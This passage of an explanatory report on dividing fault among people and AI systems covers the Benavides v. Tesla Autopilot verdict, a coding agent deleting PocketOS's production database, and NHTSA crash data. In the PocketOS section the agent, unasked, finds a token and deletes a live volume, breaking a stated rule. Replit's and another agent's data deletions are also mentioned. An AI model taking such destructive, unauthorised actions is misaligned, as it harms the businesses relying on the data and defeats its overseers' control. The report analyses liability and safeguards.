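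Whatever Tesla's motives, its complaint raises a problem for anyone setting percentages. Losing data after a crash can't have caused the crash, so it shouldn't add to a company's share of fault for the injuries. The loss may justify a separate penalty, or an inference about what the data would have shown. Jurors who think a company misled a dead woman's family may raise its percentage anyway, and no one can tell from the percentage alone whether they did.

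### The defect theories and the ruling before trial

The plaintiffs settled with McGee for an undisclosed sum and continued against Tesla. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways:

- It worked on roads it wasn't designed for. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and roads with limited access, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road.
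- It did too little to keep drivers attentive. It treated a hand on the wheel as a sign of attention, and it let drivers end a lockout in seconds.
- It braked automatically only for obstacles in the car's lane, so it did nothing about a Tahoe parked off the road.

They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. They cited the name "Autopilot", a company video in which the car supposedly drove itself, and Elon Musk's statements about the technology as evidence that Tesla encouraged too much trust. This evidence was weaker because nobody showed that McGee had seen the video, and he didn't think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car.

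Tesla asked Bloom to end the case without a trial. On 26 June 2025 she dismissed two of the four claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that this particular car differed from Tesla's intended design. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla didn't owe them the kind of duty that claim requires, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by the defence law firm WSHB. The design and warning claims went to the jury, along with the request for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

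One of the plaintiffs' experts believed that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this opinion speculation, but Bloom saw no reason to keep it from jurors, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains.

Tesla's main reply was that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented this crash. That is a serious answer to the theory about automatic braking, but a much weaker answer to the other two theories. The car had evidently detected that it wasn't on a highway, because it had limited its cruising speed to 45 mph. It also already had a lockout, which Tesla could have made harder to reset.

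Tesla had a stronger argument on causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have sped and dropped his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. The plaintiffs had to persuade jurors that McGee took his eyes off the road for so long partly because he thought the car would cope.

### The verdict and the arithmetic

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Jurors gave no reasons, but the split fits the Restatement's approach. McGee's conduct was extremely careless and led directly to the collision. Tesla had known about inattentive drivers for longer. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better, and Tesla did not respond. But its decisions were further from the harm. A factfinder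 in British Columbia could reasonably have assigned Tesla more than a third, because the distance between those decisions and the crash would not count in Tesla's favour there.

The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and the losses in the claim for Benavides at $59 million, for a total of $129 million. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most such claims in 2006, so Tesla owed only its own share:

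$$0.33 \times \$129{,}000{,}000 = \$42{,}570{,}000$$

About $23.1 million of this was for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides's estate. McGee's 67 percent came to $86.43 million. The plaintiffs can't collect any of that share from Tesla, so they have only whatever McGee paid in the settlement. Under joint and several liability, they could have pursued Tesla for the rest.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to $242.57 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

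### If the driver had been the plaintiff

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, and the jury gave them no share of the fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. A driver assigned the same percentage of fault as the driver in this case would recover nothing in most states.

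If McGee had suffered $1 million in losses and sued Tesla, he would have recovered $330,000 under the pure form and nothing under either modified form. Florida still had the pure form when Benavides's estate sued in 2021. In March 2023 it switched, for suits filed after the change, to a modified form that bars recovery by anyone more than 50 percent at fault, so a driver in McGee's position who sued now would recover nothing from Tesla for the same defect.

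In most states, a carmaker sued by an injured driver can therefore win by persuading the jury that the driver was more than half to blame, even if it can't show that its product was sound.

### The February 2026 ruling and the appeal

At the end of August 2025, Tesla asked Bloom to enter judgment in its favour, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It also asked her to cut total compensation to no more than $69 million, which would have reduced Tesla's share to about $23 million. Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments.

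Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). Several business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not industry custom in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions. They also argue that Tesla had no duty to warn anyone about the obvious danger of speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone.

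More broadly, they complain that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding a safety feature. A Model S without Autopilot would not have needed to monitor its driver with a camera or check what road it was on. That is true, but a car that steers itself gives its driver a new reason to look away, and it is reasonable to expect a new feature to come with safeguards against the risks it creates. Industry custom also doesn't settle what reasonable care requires, as Learned Hand's ruling on the tugboats showed.

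The plaintiffs argue that Autopilot encouraged the recklessness Tesla blames for the crash. Their lawyer, Adam Boumel, said after the February ruling that Tesla had put the system on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe".

The two sides also disagree about whether Tesla deserved punishment at all. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group supporting Tesla, relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom had set *Banner* apart because it concerned what a plaintiff may plead rather than trial evidence. The foundation replies that the plaintiff in *Banner* had sought punitive damages only after both sides finished exchanging evidence.

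The size of the punitive award also depends on the jury's percentages. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages awarded to each claimant. The plaintiffs apply the cap to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters apply it to the company's $42.57 million share, which would allow up to $127.71 million. Bloom used the larger figure.

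The Chamber's brief objects that, under that reading, a company only 1 percent responsible for losses of $1 million would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs' reading isn't absurd, because Tesla's conduct was just as dangerous even though McGee was reckless too. But *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2023) is a difficult precedent for them. In that case, the Florida Supreme Court compared a punitive award with the $150,000 the defendant owed after a 50 percent reduction for fault, not with the $300,000 the jury had found.

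Tesla's supporters argue separately that the U.S. Constitution allows no more than one dollar in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation in a case like this. The table shows what Tesla would owe, before interest, under each outcome if the appeals court leaves the $129 million and the 33 percent unchanged.

| Outcome on punitive damages | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
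| Award stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| One-to-one limit | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |

If the cap on punitive damages depends on Tesla's share of the fault, each percentage point is worth $1.29 million in compensation and up to $3.87 million in punitive damages.

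The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

### Comparing carelessness with a defect

The jurors in *Benavides* had to compare a defect in Tesla's car with the carelessness of its driver, McGee. The plaintiffs tried the case entirely on strict liability, so they had to prove that the car was defective but not that Tesla had been careless. Critics have long said that the two can't be meaningfully compared, because a defect is a condition of a product and negligence is something a person does. If the manufacturer took every reasonable care, its fault is zero, and a careless driver would bear all of the fault.

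The California Supreme Court dealt with this in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). A driver had died when his car hit a barrier and he was thrown out through a door with an allegedly defective latch. There was evidence that he had been drunk and wasn't wearing his seat belt. The majority held that jurors could reduce the damages for his carelessness, even in a strict liability claim. It thought a fair result mattered more than consistent terminology, and noted that the manufacturer would still pay for its own part. Justice Bernard Jefferson objected that jurors had no common measure for comparing a defect in a latch with a driver's carelessness.

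Jefferson's objection is weaker when the defect is in the design. Jurors applying the risk-utility test already judge a choice that somebody made, often knowing the danger. So they can sensibly compare Tesla's decision to let drivers reset a lockout in seconds with McGee's decision to reach for his phone.

When a manufacturing defect occurs despite a factory's care, such as a single cracked part, nobody has made a bad choice, so an assessor can compare only the causal link. Some failures by AI agents could be similar. An agent might handle an instruction correctly in 9,999 of 10,000 tests and get it wrong for one customer, with no affordable way to prevent the mistake. If the law still makes the developer pay, an assessor can assign the developer 30 percent of the responsibility but should explain that the figure doesn't mean the developer was careless. The Restatement uses "responsibility"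 instead of "fault" for much the same reason.

Legislatures have mostly decided in favor of making the comparison. Washington's statute defines fault to include conduct that makes someone strictly liable, and Florida's rules for dividing damages cover product liability claims. The EU's new directive lets courts reduce a manufacturer's strict liability for the victim's own fault. None of these laws supplies the common measure Jefferson was looking for. But a rough comparison seems fairer than the alternatives, which are to ignore the injured person's carelessness or to let it defeat the claim.

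### How repeatable the percentages are

Two careful juries could hear the same evidence and assign different percentages of fault. A case normally gets only one jury, so courts rarely learn whether another would have disagreed. Research on this question therefore relies on experiments and on patterns across many verdicts.

In 1998 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues David Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked 899 people in Texas to judge a set of injury cases. When people used a rating scale, they largely agreed on how outrageous a company's behaviour was and how severely it deserved punishment, but their dollar awards were erratic. A percentage of fault has a fixed top and bottom, like a rating, so it will probably vary less than a sum of money, although the experiment didn't test that directly.

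The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study mostly divided fault in line with their own rankings of the parties. But people who agree on a ranking can still assign very different percentages, since 51–49 and 90–10 put the parties in the same order.

Jurors can also count the same fault twice. In experiments published in 1999, Douglas Zickafoose and Brian Bornstein found that mock jurors tended to award lower damages when the injured person was partly at fault, even though the court would reduce the award again. Suppose someone with losses of $100,000 is 20 percent at fault. If jurors write down $80,000 to allow for this, the court takes off another 20 percent and the person receives $64,000.

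Real verdicts suggest the legal consequences can influence the percentages too. In 2012 the legal scholars Eli Best and John Donohue compared almost a thousand verdicts from states with the pure and modified forms. Juries in modified states were substantially less likely to find the injured person more than 50 percent at fault. Some of the gap could come from which cases reach trial, because people who expect to be found mostly at fault have little reason to sue in those states. But the gap would also appear if jurors lowered the percentage so that a badly hurt person could receive some compensation.

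A rough calculation shows how much variation might remain without such nudging. Suppose individual jurors' estimates of one party's share have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each jury settles on its members' average. The standard deviation between juries would be 15/√12, or about 4.3 points, for 12-person juries and about 6.1 points for six-person juries. The 15-point figure is invented, and real jurors influence each other, so the true spread could be larger or smaller. In *Benavides*, a difference of 4.3 points would be worth about $5.5 million in compensation.

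An assessor outside court can measure the variation by having several people read the same written findings and choose percentages separately before they discuss them. Suppose five people do this for the café case, counting the manager's carelessness as part of the company's, and give the company 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent of the fault. If the law and the contract allow the claim, the company could recover between $14,400 and $21,600 from the software firm under the pure form, which is a tolerable range for a settlement.

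Under a modified form that bars recovery when the claimant is more than 50 percent at fault, three of the five assessors would give the company at least $18,000 and the other two would give it nothing. Averaging their answers to exactly 50 percent would hide how close the case is. They would do better to identify what they disagree about, such as whether the firm knew that its agent over-ordered, and see whether more evidence can settle it.

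## A worked case of a coding agent that deleted a company's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the storage volume that held the company's live data. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the volume.

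The AI Incident Database lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS as the deployer. Railway did not build or deploy the agent, so neither label fits it, but it decided what a program with the right key could delete and how quickly.

Most of the public evidence comes from PocketOS and Railway, two companies with an interest in how fault is assigned. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Leib (2026) interviewed Crane for the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* and obtained a statement from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Leib also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but quoted neither.

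### The timeline

The timeline should start before the deletion, because Railway's fault depends partly on what it already knew. On 13 April, another customer reported deleting the wrong volume of live data with the same command that PocketOS's agent later used (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the command deleted a volume immediately and permanently. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

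| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Another customer loses live data through the same command | antjanlaban |
| Unknown | PocketOS creates a token, a kind of digital key, for managing web addresses and stores it in a file | Crane |
| 24 April, afternoon | Working in a test copy of the system, the agent meets a credential that doesn't match, finds the token and deletes the live volume | Crane; Abdelwahab confirms the token and the command |
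| Unknown | Someone at PocketOS approves the command, if anyone does | None |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway on X | Crane |
| 25 April | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of their bookings | Crane |
| 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data | Leib |
| By 28 April | Railway makes deletions through the command reversible for 48 hours | Abdelwahab |

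Cooper told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. If they had restored it on Friday, the rental firms would have had their bookings on Saturday morning, so the slow recovery caused much of the harm. The reason for the delay is unclear. Crane reports that Cooper replied on Friday that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but later in the same post complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

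### What is disputed or unknown

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but that PocketOS's token covered its whole account. Crane was wrong, then, that no narrower token existed. But these limits restrict only where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live volume. In August, someone replying to dimau in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* confirmed that Railway still had no read-only tokens.

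They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed that the agent had destroyed them, leaving only a copy three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept offsite copies for disasters. For two days, PocketOS could not see or use the backups or the offsite copies.

The agent's "confession" is weak evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. Futurism noted that Crane's account relies heavily on this after-the-fact self-diagnosis. The agent also wrote that it had broken an explicit rule, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is arguably worse, but the rule's wording doesn't cover it.

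The most important unknown is how PocketOS had set up Cursor. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, a documentation page from May 2026, the agent's commands ran by default in a sandbox, a restricted space from which they could reach few or no websites. Railway's address was not on the default list. If the same defaults applied in April, the deletion command should have failed unless one of these things happened:

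- Someone approved it when Cursor asked.
- Someone had earlier told Cursor to let commands of that type run freely.
- PocketOS had opened up network access or chosen "Run Everything", a setting under which Cursor never asks.
- The sandbox didn't work.

In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a Railway customer, document8n, passed on a report that the agent was in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit it to reading until someone approves a plan. Crane doesn't claim this about his own case, though he mentions that a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious Plan Mode bug in December 2025.

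### The contributing factors

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The agent's decision was one of several factors, and most of the others resulted from decisions by a person or company.

| Factor | Would changing it have prevented the loss? | Who controlled it |
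|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume without being asked | Yes | Anthropic and Cursor |
| The token was in a file the agent could read | Probably | PocketOS, and Cursor through its file-access settings |
| The token could delete live data | Yes | Railway, and PocketOS in choosing the token |
| The command took effect at once | Mostly, because PocketOS could have undone it | Railway |
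| The backups became unavailable with the volume | Mostly | Railway |
| PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere | Mostly | PocketOS |
| Nothing in Cursor stopped the command | Yes | Cursor, or PocketOS if it had switched the safeguards off |
| Railway took until the weekend to recover the data | Mostly | Railway |

It is harder to judge whether marketing contributed to the loss. The day before the deletion, Railway promoted a service that connects AI agents to its platform. PocketOS's agent didn't use that service, so the promotion probably didn't cause the loss, but it shows that Railway expected agents to send commands to its systems. Cursor's marketing could have had a more direct effect. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy live systems, and he told Leib, "I thought we were protected." An assessor would need evidence that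 PocketOS relied on that claim, for example by leaving out a safeguard of its own, to treat it as a cause.

Crane mainly proposes that a destructive command should need a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, would not achieve this because an agent can type a name. A 48-hour delay is a better safeguard because it works even if everyone misses the mistake at first.

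### Judging the four companies

**Railway** has the most evidence against it. It had already built the delay for deletions on its website, so it knew that people delete things by mistake and that a delay was practical. It extended the delay to the command within days of the incident. A court might not admit that change as proof of negligence, but this problem doesn't apply to the earlier delay on the website. The customer who lost data on 13 April had given Railway a specific warning. Customers had also been asking on Railway's *Feedback* page for separate permissions for test and live systems.

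In Railway's defence, the command came with a valid token, and Abdelwahab points out that customers' automated scripts had relied on such commands running immediately. Railway's documentation also warned that the deletion was permanent. These points are a better defence of the original design than of keeping it while encouraging AI agents to use the platform. Abdelwahab himself describes agents as acting on an interpretation of a task that "can drift". Railway's share of the fault should rise if its staff had discussed this danger before April, or if they could have restored the data on Friday and didn't check.

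**PocketOS** could have kept the token where the agent couldn't reach it and stored a recent copy of its data outside Railway. Its excuse for the token is fairly good, since Crane says Railway never warned him how much the token could do, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one participant was less forgiving and suggested that anyone who keeps such keys out of "a random file" should be fine. The advice is sound but assumes that people know which keys are dangerous.

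PocketOS has a weaker excuse for the backups. Railway's *Backups* page includes the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Crane accepts that it was there, though he calls it buried. An earlier customer, tlonny, had noticed the problem and asked for a way around it in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. A nightly copy to another provider would probably have cost PocketOS far less than losing three months of bookings. Its share of the fault should rise if it chose "Run Everything", approved the deletion without reading it, or let the test and live systems share a volume. The last possibility comes only from the agent's remark that it hadn't checked whether they did.

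By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene. If Cursor showed an approval prompt first, the person who answered it is a supervisor like the café manager, and the assessor needs to know what the screen showed. If there was no prompt, the assessor needs to judge the decision to let the agent run without one, whoever made it.

**Cursor** built the product that searched for a key and used it to do something nobody had asked for. Cursor had reason to expect something like this, because its own users had reported destructive commands and Replit's agent had deleted a customer's live data in July 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted Replit's Amjad Masad as saying that this "should never be possible". If PocketOS was using the default settings and the command still got through, Cursor was probably at fault, and more so if the agent was in Plan Mode. If PocketOS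 had switched the protections off after a clear warning, Cursor's share of the fault should be small. By August, Cursor's *Terminal integration* page described a new default in which another AI model screens risky commands. That suggests a further safeguard was possible, but not that it would have been reliable in April.

**Anthropic** trained the model that chose to delete the volume, and that choice was the most immediate cause. But Anthropic didn't control the token, Cursor's settings or Railway's command, and nothing public shows what its tests had revealed about this kind of behaviour. Crane left the model's role for a later article. An investigator could replay the task many times with the same model and with others. Anthropic's share of the fault should rise if Opus 4.6 often deleted things to get past an obstacle and Anthropic knew this, or could easily have found out, before release.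 Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Anthropic's own coding agent later deleted 48,000 files, but a later incident can't show what the company knew in April.

### Two sets of percentages

The following illustrations fill the gaps in the evidence with opposite assumptions. Neither is an estimate of what a court would find.

| | Illustration A | Illustration B |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's settings | PocketOS used the defaults, and the command ran without approval | PocketOS had chosen "Run Everything" after a clear warning |
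| Token | PocketOS had no sign that it could delete data | PocketOS saw narrower options and chose the widest |
| Backups | PocketOS thought they were stored separately | PocketOS had read the warning and kept no other recent copy |
| Model | Anthropic's tests had shown it deleting things to get past obstacles | Thorough tests had shown no such tendency |
| **Railway's share** | 45% | 30% |
| **Cursor's share** | 25% | 10% |
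| **Anthropic's share** | 10% | 0% |
| **PocketOS's share** | 20% | 60% |

In illustration A, Railway has the largest share of fault because it had a proven safeguard and left it out of the command that agents were likely to use. PocketOS still has 20 percent because it depended on one provider for all its recent data. In illustration B, PocketOS knowingly gave up three protections. Railway still has 30 percent because its command left just as little room for error whatever PocketOS chose, and Cursor has 10 percent because it offered a setting with no exception for destructive commands.

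Suppose PocketOS lost $100,000 and the law allowed it to sue for negligence, though it is uncertain whether the law does so when nobody is hurt and the damage is to data. Under the pure form of comparative negligence, PocketOS could recover $80,000 in illustration A and $40,000 in illustration B. Under a modified form, it could still recover $80,000 in A but would get nothing in B because it was more than half at fault.

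### How the contracts could override the percentages

PocketOS had agreed to its suppliers' terms, and American courts generally enforce contract terms between businesses that limit liability for ordinary carelessness. Cursor's *Terms of Service*, in a version from September 2026, cap what the company owes a customer at the greater of six months' fees or $100, and exclude indirect losses, including lost profits. A customer who lets the agent run code without confirmation assumes "all risks", including data loss. The version in force in April had taken effect on 13 January, according to ConductAtlas, and its wording may have differed. But Schneider (2025) reported in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that users already had to bear all risks of using the AI's suggestions.

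Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups, excludes liability for the loss or recovery of data, and caps any other liability at twelve months' fees. PocketOS, a small business, may have been on different terms. Clauses like Railway's are common in the industry. AWS, for example, makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it.

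Suppose that PocketOS had paid Cursor $1,200 over six months and Railway $6,000 over a year, and had no contract with Anthropic because it got the model through Cursor. The table uses the pure form and several liability.

| | Illustration A | Illustration B |
|---|---|---|
| No contract limits | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Caps apply | $17,200 | $7,200 |
| Caps and exclusions all apply | $10,000 | $0 |

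The caps make most of the argument over percentages irrelevant. Raising Railway's share from 30 to 45 percent would add $15,000 to its bill without a contract, but adds nothing when a contract caps what it owes. The $10,000 left in the bottom row is Anthropic's share in illustration A. Contract limits can therefore make the company with the smallest share the most attractive to sue, especially where joint and several liability applies.

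The contracts also specify which state's law applies. Cursor's terms specify Texas law, which bars claimants who are more than 50 percent at fault from recovering damages. Railway's enterprise agreement specifies California law, which uses pure comparative fault and has no such bar. In illustration B, even without the caps, PocketOS could therefore lose its claim to $10,000 from Cursor but keep its claim to $30,000 from Railway.

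PocketOS's best way around Railway's liability limits would be the agreement's exception for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. The customer's report on 13 April helps PocketOS because Railway knew of an actual loss from that date. But Railway had only eleven days after the report to redesign the command, and it had documented how the command worked. On the public evidence, Railway's conduct looks like ordinary carelessness. That could change if internal messages showed that Railway had postponed the fix for years despite repeated losses.

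The rental firms had no say in any of these choices and deserve no share of the fault. Their contracts were with PocketOS, so they would probably claim against it first. If they sued Railway instead, the enterprise agreement could require PocketOS to cover Railway's losses to the extent that PocketOS's negligence caused them.

### The missing records

Cursor's log of the session is the most important missing record. It should show which settings were on, whether anyone approved the command, and what the approval screen displayed. Those facts alone could move the finding most of the way from one illustration to the other. The full log would also show the agent's instructions, and perhaps whether the agent had identified the volume as live before deleting it.

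The next most important evidence is Railway's records of how PocketOS created the token, including the page as it looked that day, and Railway's internal messages about the command from before 24 April. Railway's messages from that weekend would show when its staff first realised they could recover the data. Anthropic's test results also matter, but mainly for a share of the fault that is small in both illustrations.

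## What autonomous vehicle crash records can and cannot show about fault

In the PocketOS case, the companies largely decide which records to publish. Companies that make or run automated cars have less choice. Since 2021, NHTSA has required them to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order, and it publishes most of what they submit. These reports are probably the largest public collection of records on harm that both people and AI systems helped to cause. NHTSA collects them to find defects, so readers have to infer who was at fault.

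### What companies must report

The order applies only to the companies it names, currently 106 according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. These companies make vehicles, parts or software, or operate automated fleets. The order doesn't require individual drivers to report anything.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash on an American public road if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The company must therefore report the crash even if the system switched off a second before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as use. The reporting deadline depends on the type of system and the harm.

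| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An airbag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck took a vehicle away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 only | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and the automated car hit something or crashed alone | 15th of the next month | No report |
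| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the claim. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

These rules date from an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, a hospital visit or a pedestrian, and had to send an update within ten days. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however small. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline partly because its staff often didn't follow up for several days. Consumer Reports criticised a different change, which ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed.

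In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order in its current form. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Without that regulation, the order expires in April 2028.

### No field for fault

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines the 137 fields that the agency published for crashes reported before the 2025 amendment. None of them records fault, who had the right of way, or whether anyone broke a traffic law. One field identifies the person "responsible for the operation" of the car, but this means whoever had the job of driving or taking over, not whoever caused the crash. NHTSA has since shortened the form.

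Several fields help an assessor. They record how each vehicle was moving, where the damage was, how fast the automated car was going, whether it was within the conditions its system was designed for, and whether the police were investigating. The most useful field is usually the narrative, in which the company describes in its own words what happened before, during and after the crash.

A crash narrative from September 2026, reposted in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a driverless Waymo in Atlanta that had stopped at a red light in a left-turn lane. Another car moved into the lane and hit it from behind, and a passenger in the Waymo reported a moderate injury. If the narrative is accurate, the other driver was very probably at fault. But Waymo wrote it, and the other driver had no chance to add anything.

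California has its own reporting system. Since 2014, companies testing automated cars there have had to report any crash that hurt someone or damaged property, however slightly, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The companies have ten days to send a form to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

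California's form collects more information relevant to fault than the federal one, because it has boxes for inattention and for a cited traffic violation. The company still fills it in, often before any police inquiry has finished, so an empty box doesn't mean nobody broke the law. The DMV began rewriting its rules for automated vehicles in 2025, so an assessor should check which version applied on the date of a crash. Starting in July 2026, a separate state law, AB 1777, lets police notify a manufacturer when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Those notices could eventually be better evidence of fault than the crash reports.

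### Why the two sets of counts can't be compared

NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving driver assistance each year. The first forecast looks high, even though fleets are growing quickly, because it is more than six times the rate in early 2025. NHTSA staff counted only 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving systems in the four years to June 2025, about 430 of them in the last six months.

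Even exact totals wouldn't show which kind of system was safer. The table of deadlines explains part of the problem, since a $1,500 scrape counts for an automated driving system but not for driver assistance. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists several others:

- Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.
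- A company that runs its own fleet learns of nearly every crash. A carmaker that has sold its cars to the public may hear of a crash only if the owner complains.
- Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative, the software version and the operating conditions confidential.
- Several reports may describe the same crash, although the 2025 amendment made this less common.
- Some companies have mislabelled driver assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse.

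When carmakers learn of different shares of their cars' crashes, the one with more crashes can look safer. Suppose one company's cars have 100 reportable crashes and send it data about all of them. Another company's cars have 300, but it learns of only a fifth. Even if both companies honestly report every crash they know about, the second reports 60 and looks safer, although its cars had three times as many.

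People mostly use driver assistance on highways, while robotaxis have done most of their driving on city streets. Driver-assistance crash counts also mix failures by the system with failures by the driver. NHTSA warns that the order does not support "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

Researchers can compare one company's vehicles with human drivers, but it takes considerable work. IIHS started with reports from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and excluded incidents in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road, or no real crash had occurred. It judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. For example, it counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but not merely because someone complained of pain and left the scene.

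Waymo was the only company that had published its mileage. Over about 50 million driverless miles, its cars were in 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate was 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 76 percent lower in Phoenix, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS counted every such crash involving a Waymo, so a crash in which the Waymo ran a red light would count the same as one in which another car hit it at a red light.

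### Who hit whom

Christopher Wiacek of NHTSA came closer to addressing responsibility in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (2026). Analysts read the reports of the 1,493 crashes and recorded the type of crash, how the automated car was moving, whether a safety driver was present and which vehicle struck the other. They did not code fault, and in a companion presentation on the same crashes, Espeland (2026) stated that "no safety claims are being made".

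Ordinary passenger vehicles accounted for 1,437 of the crashes. Of these, 31 percent were rear-end collisions and 21 percent were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. The automated car was in front in 97 percent of the rear-end collisions. The table omits a few crashes in which the system was off at impact for some other reason.

| Who was driving at impact | Another vehicle hit the automated car | The automated car hit the vehicle ahead |
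|---|---|---|
| Automated system, no safety driver | 256 | 6 |
| Automated system, safety driver watching | 156 | 0 |
| Safety driver, after switching the system off | 15 | 6 |

When a safety driver had taken over, the automated car was the one behind in 6 of 21 crashes, compared with 6 of 418 when the system was still driving. The numbers are small, and safety drivers presumably take over when something is already going wrong. Counting the six crashes after a takeover as human errors could therefore blame the driver for a situation that the software created.

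Sideswipes were similar, with another vehicle hitting the automated car in 94 percent of them. About one in ten of all crashes involved a single vehicle moving forward, usually into an object, though some involved pedestrians or animals. No other driver hit the automated car in these crashes, so they are a better place to look for the software's mistakes.

### Whether being hit from behind clears the automated car

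American courts usually presume that a driver who hits the car in front was careless, because drivers should leave enough room to stop. The driver can rebut this by showing that the car in front braked hard for no good reason. An automated car might brake this way if its software mistakes a shadow or a plastic bag for an obstacle.

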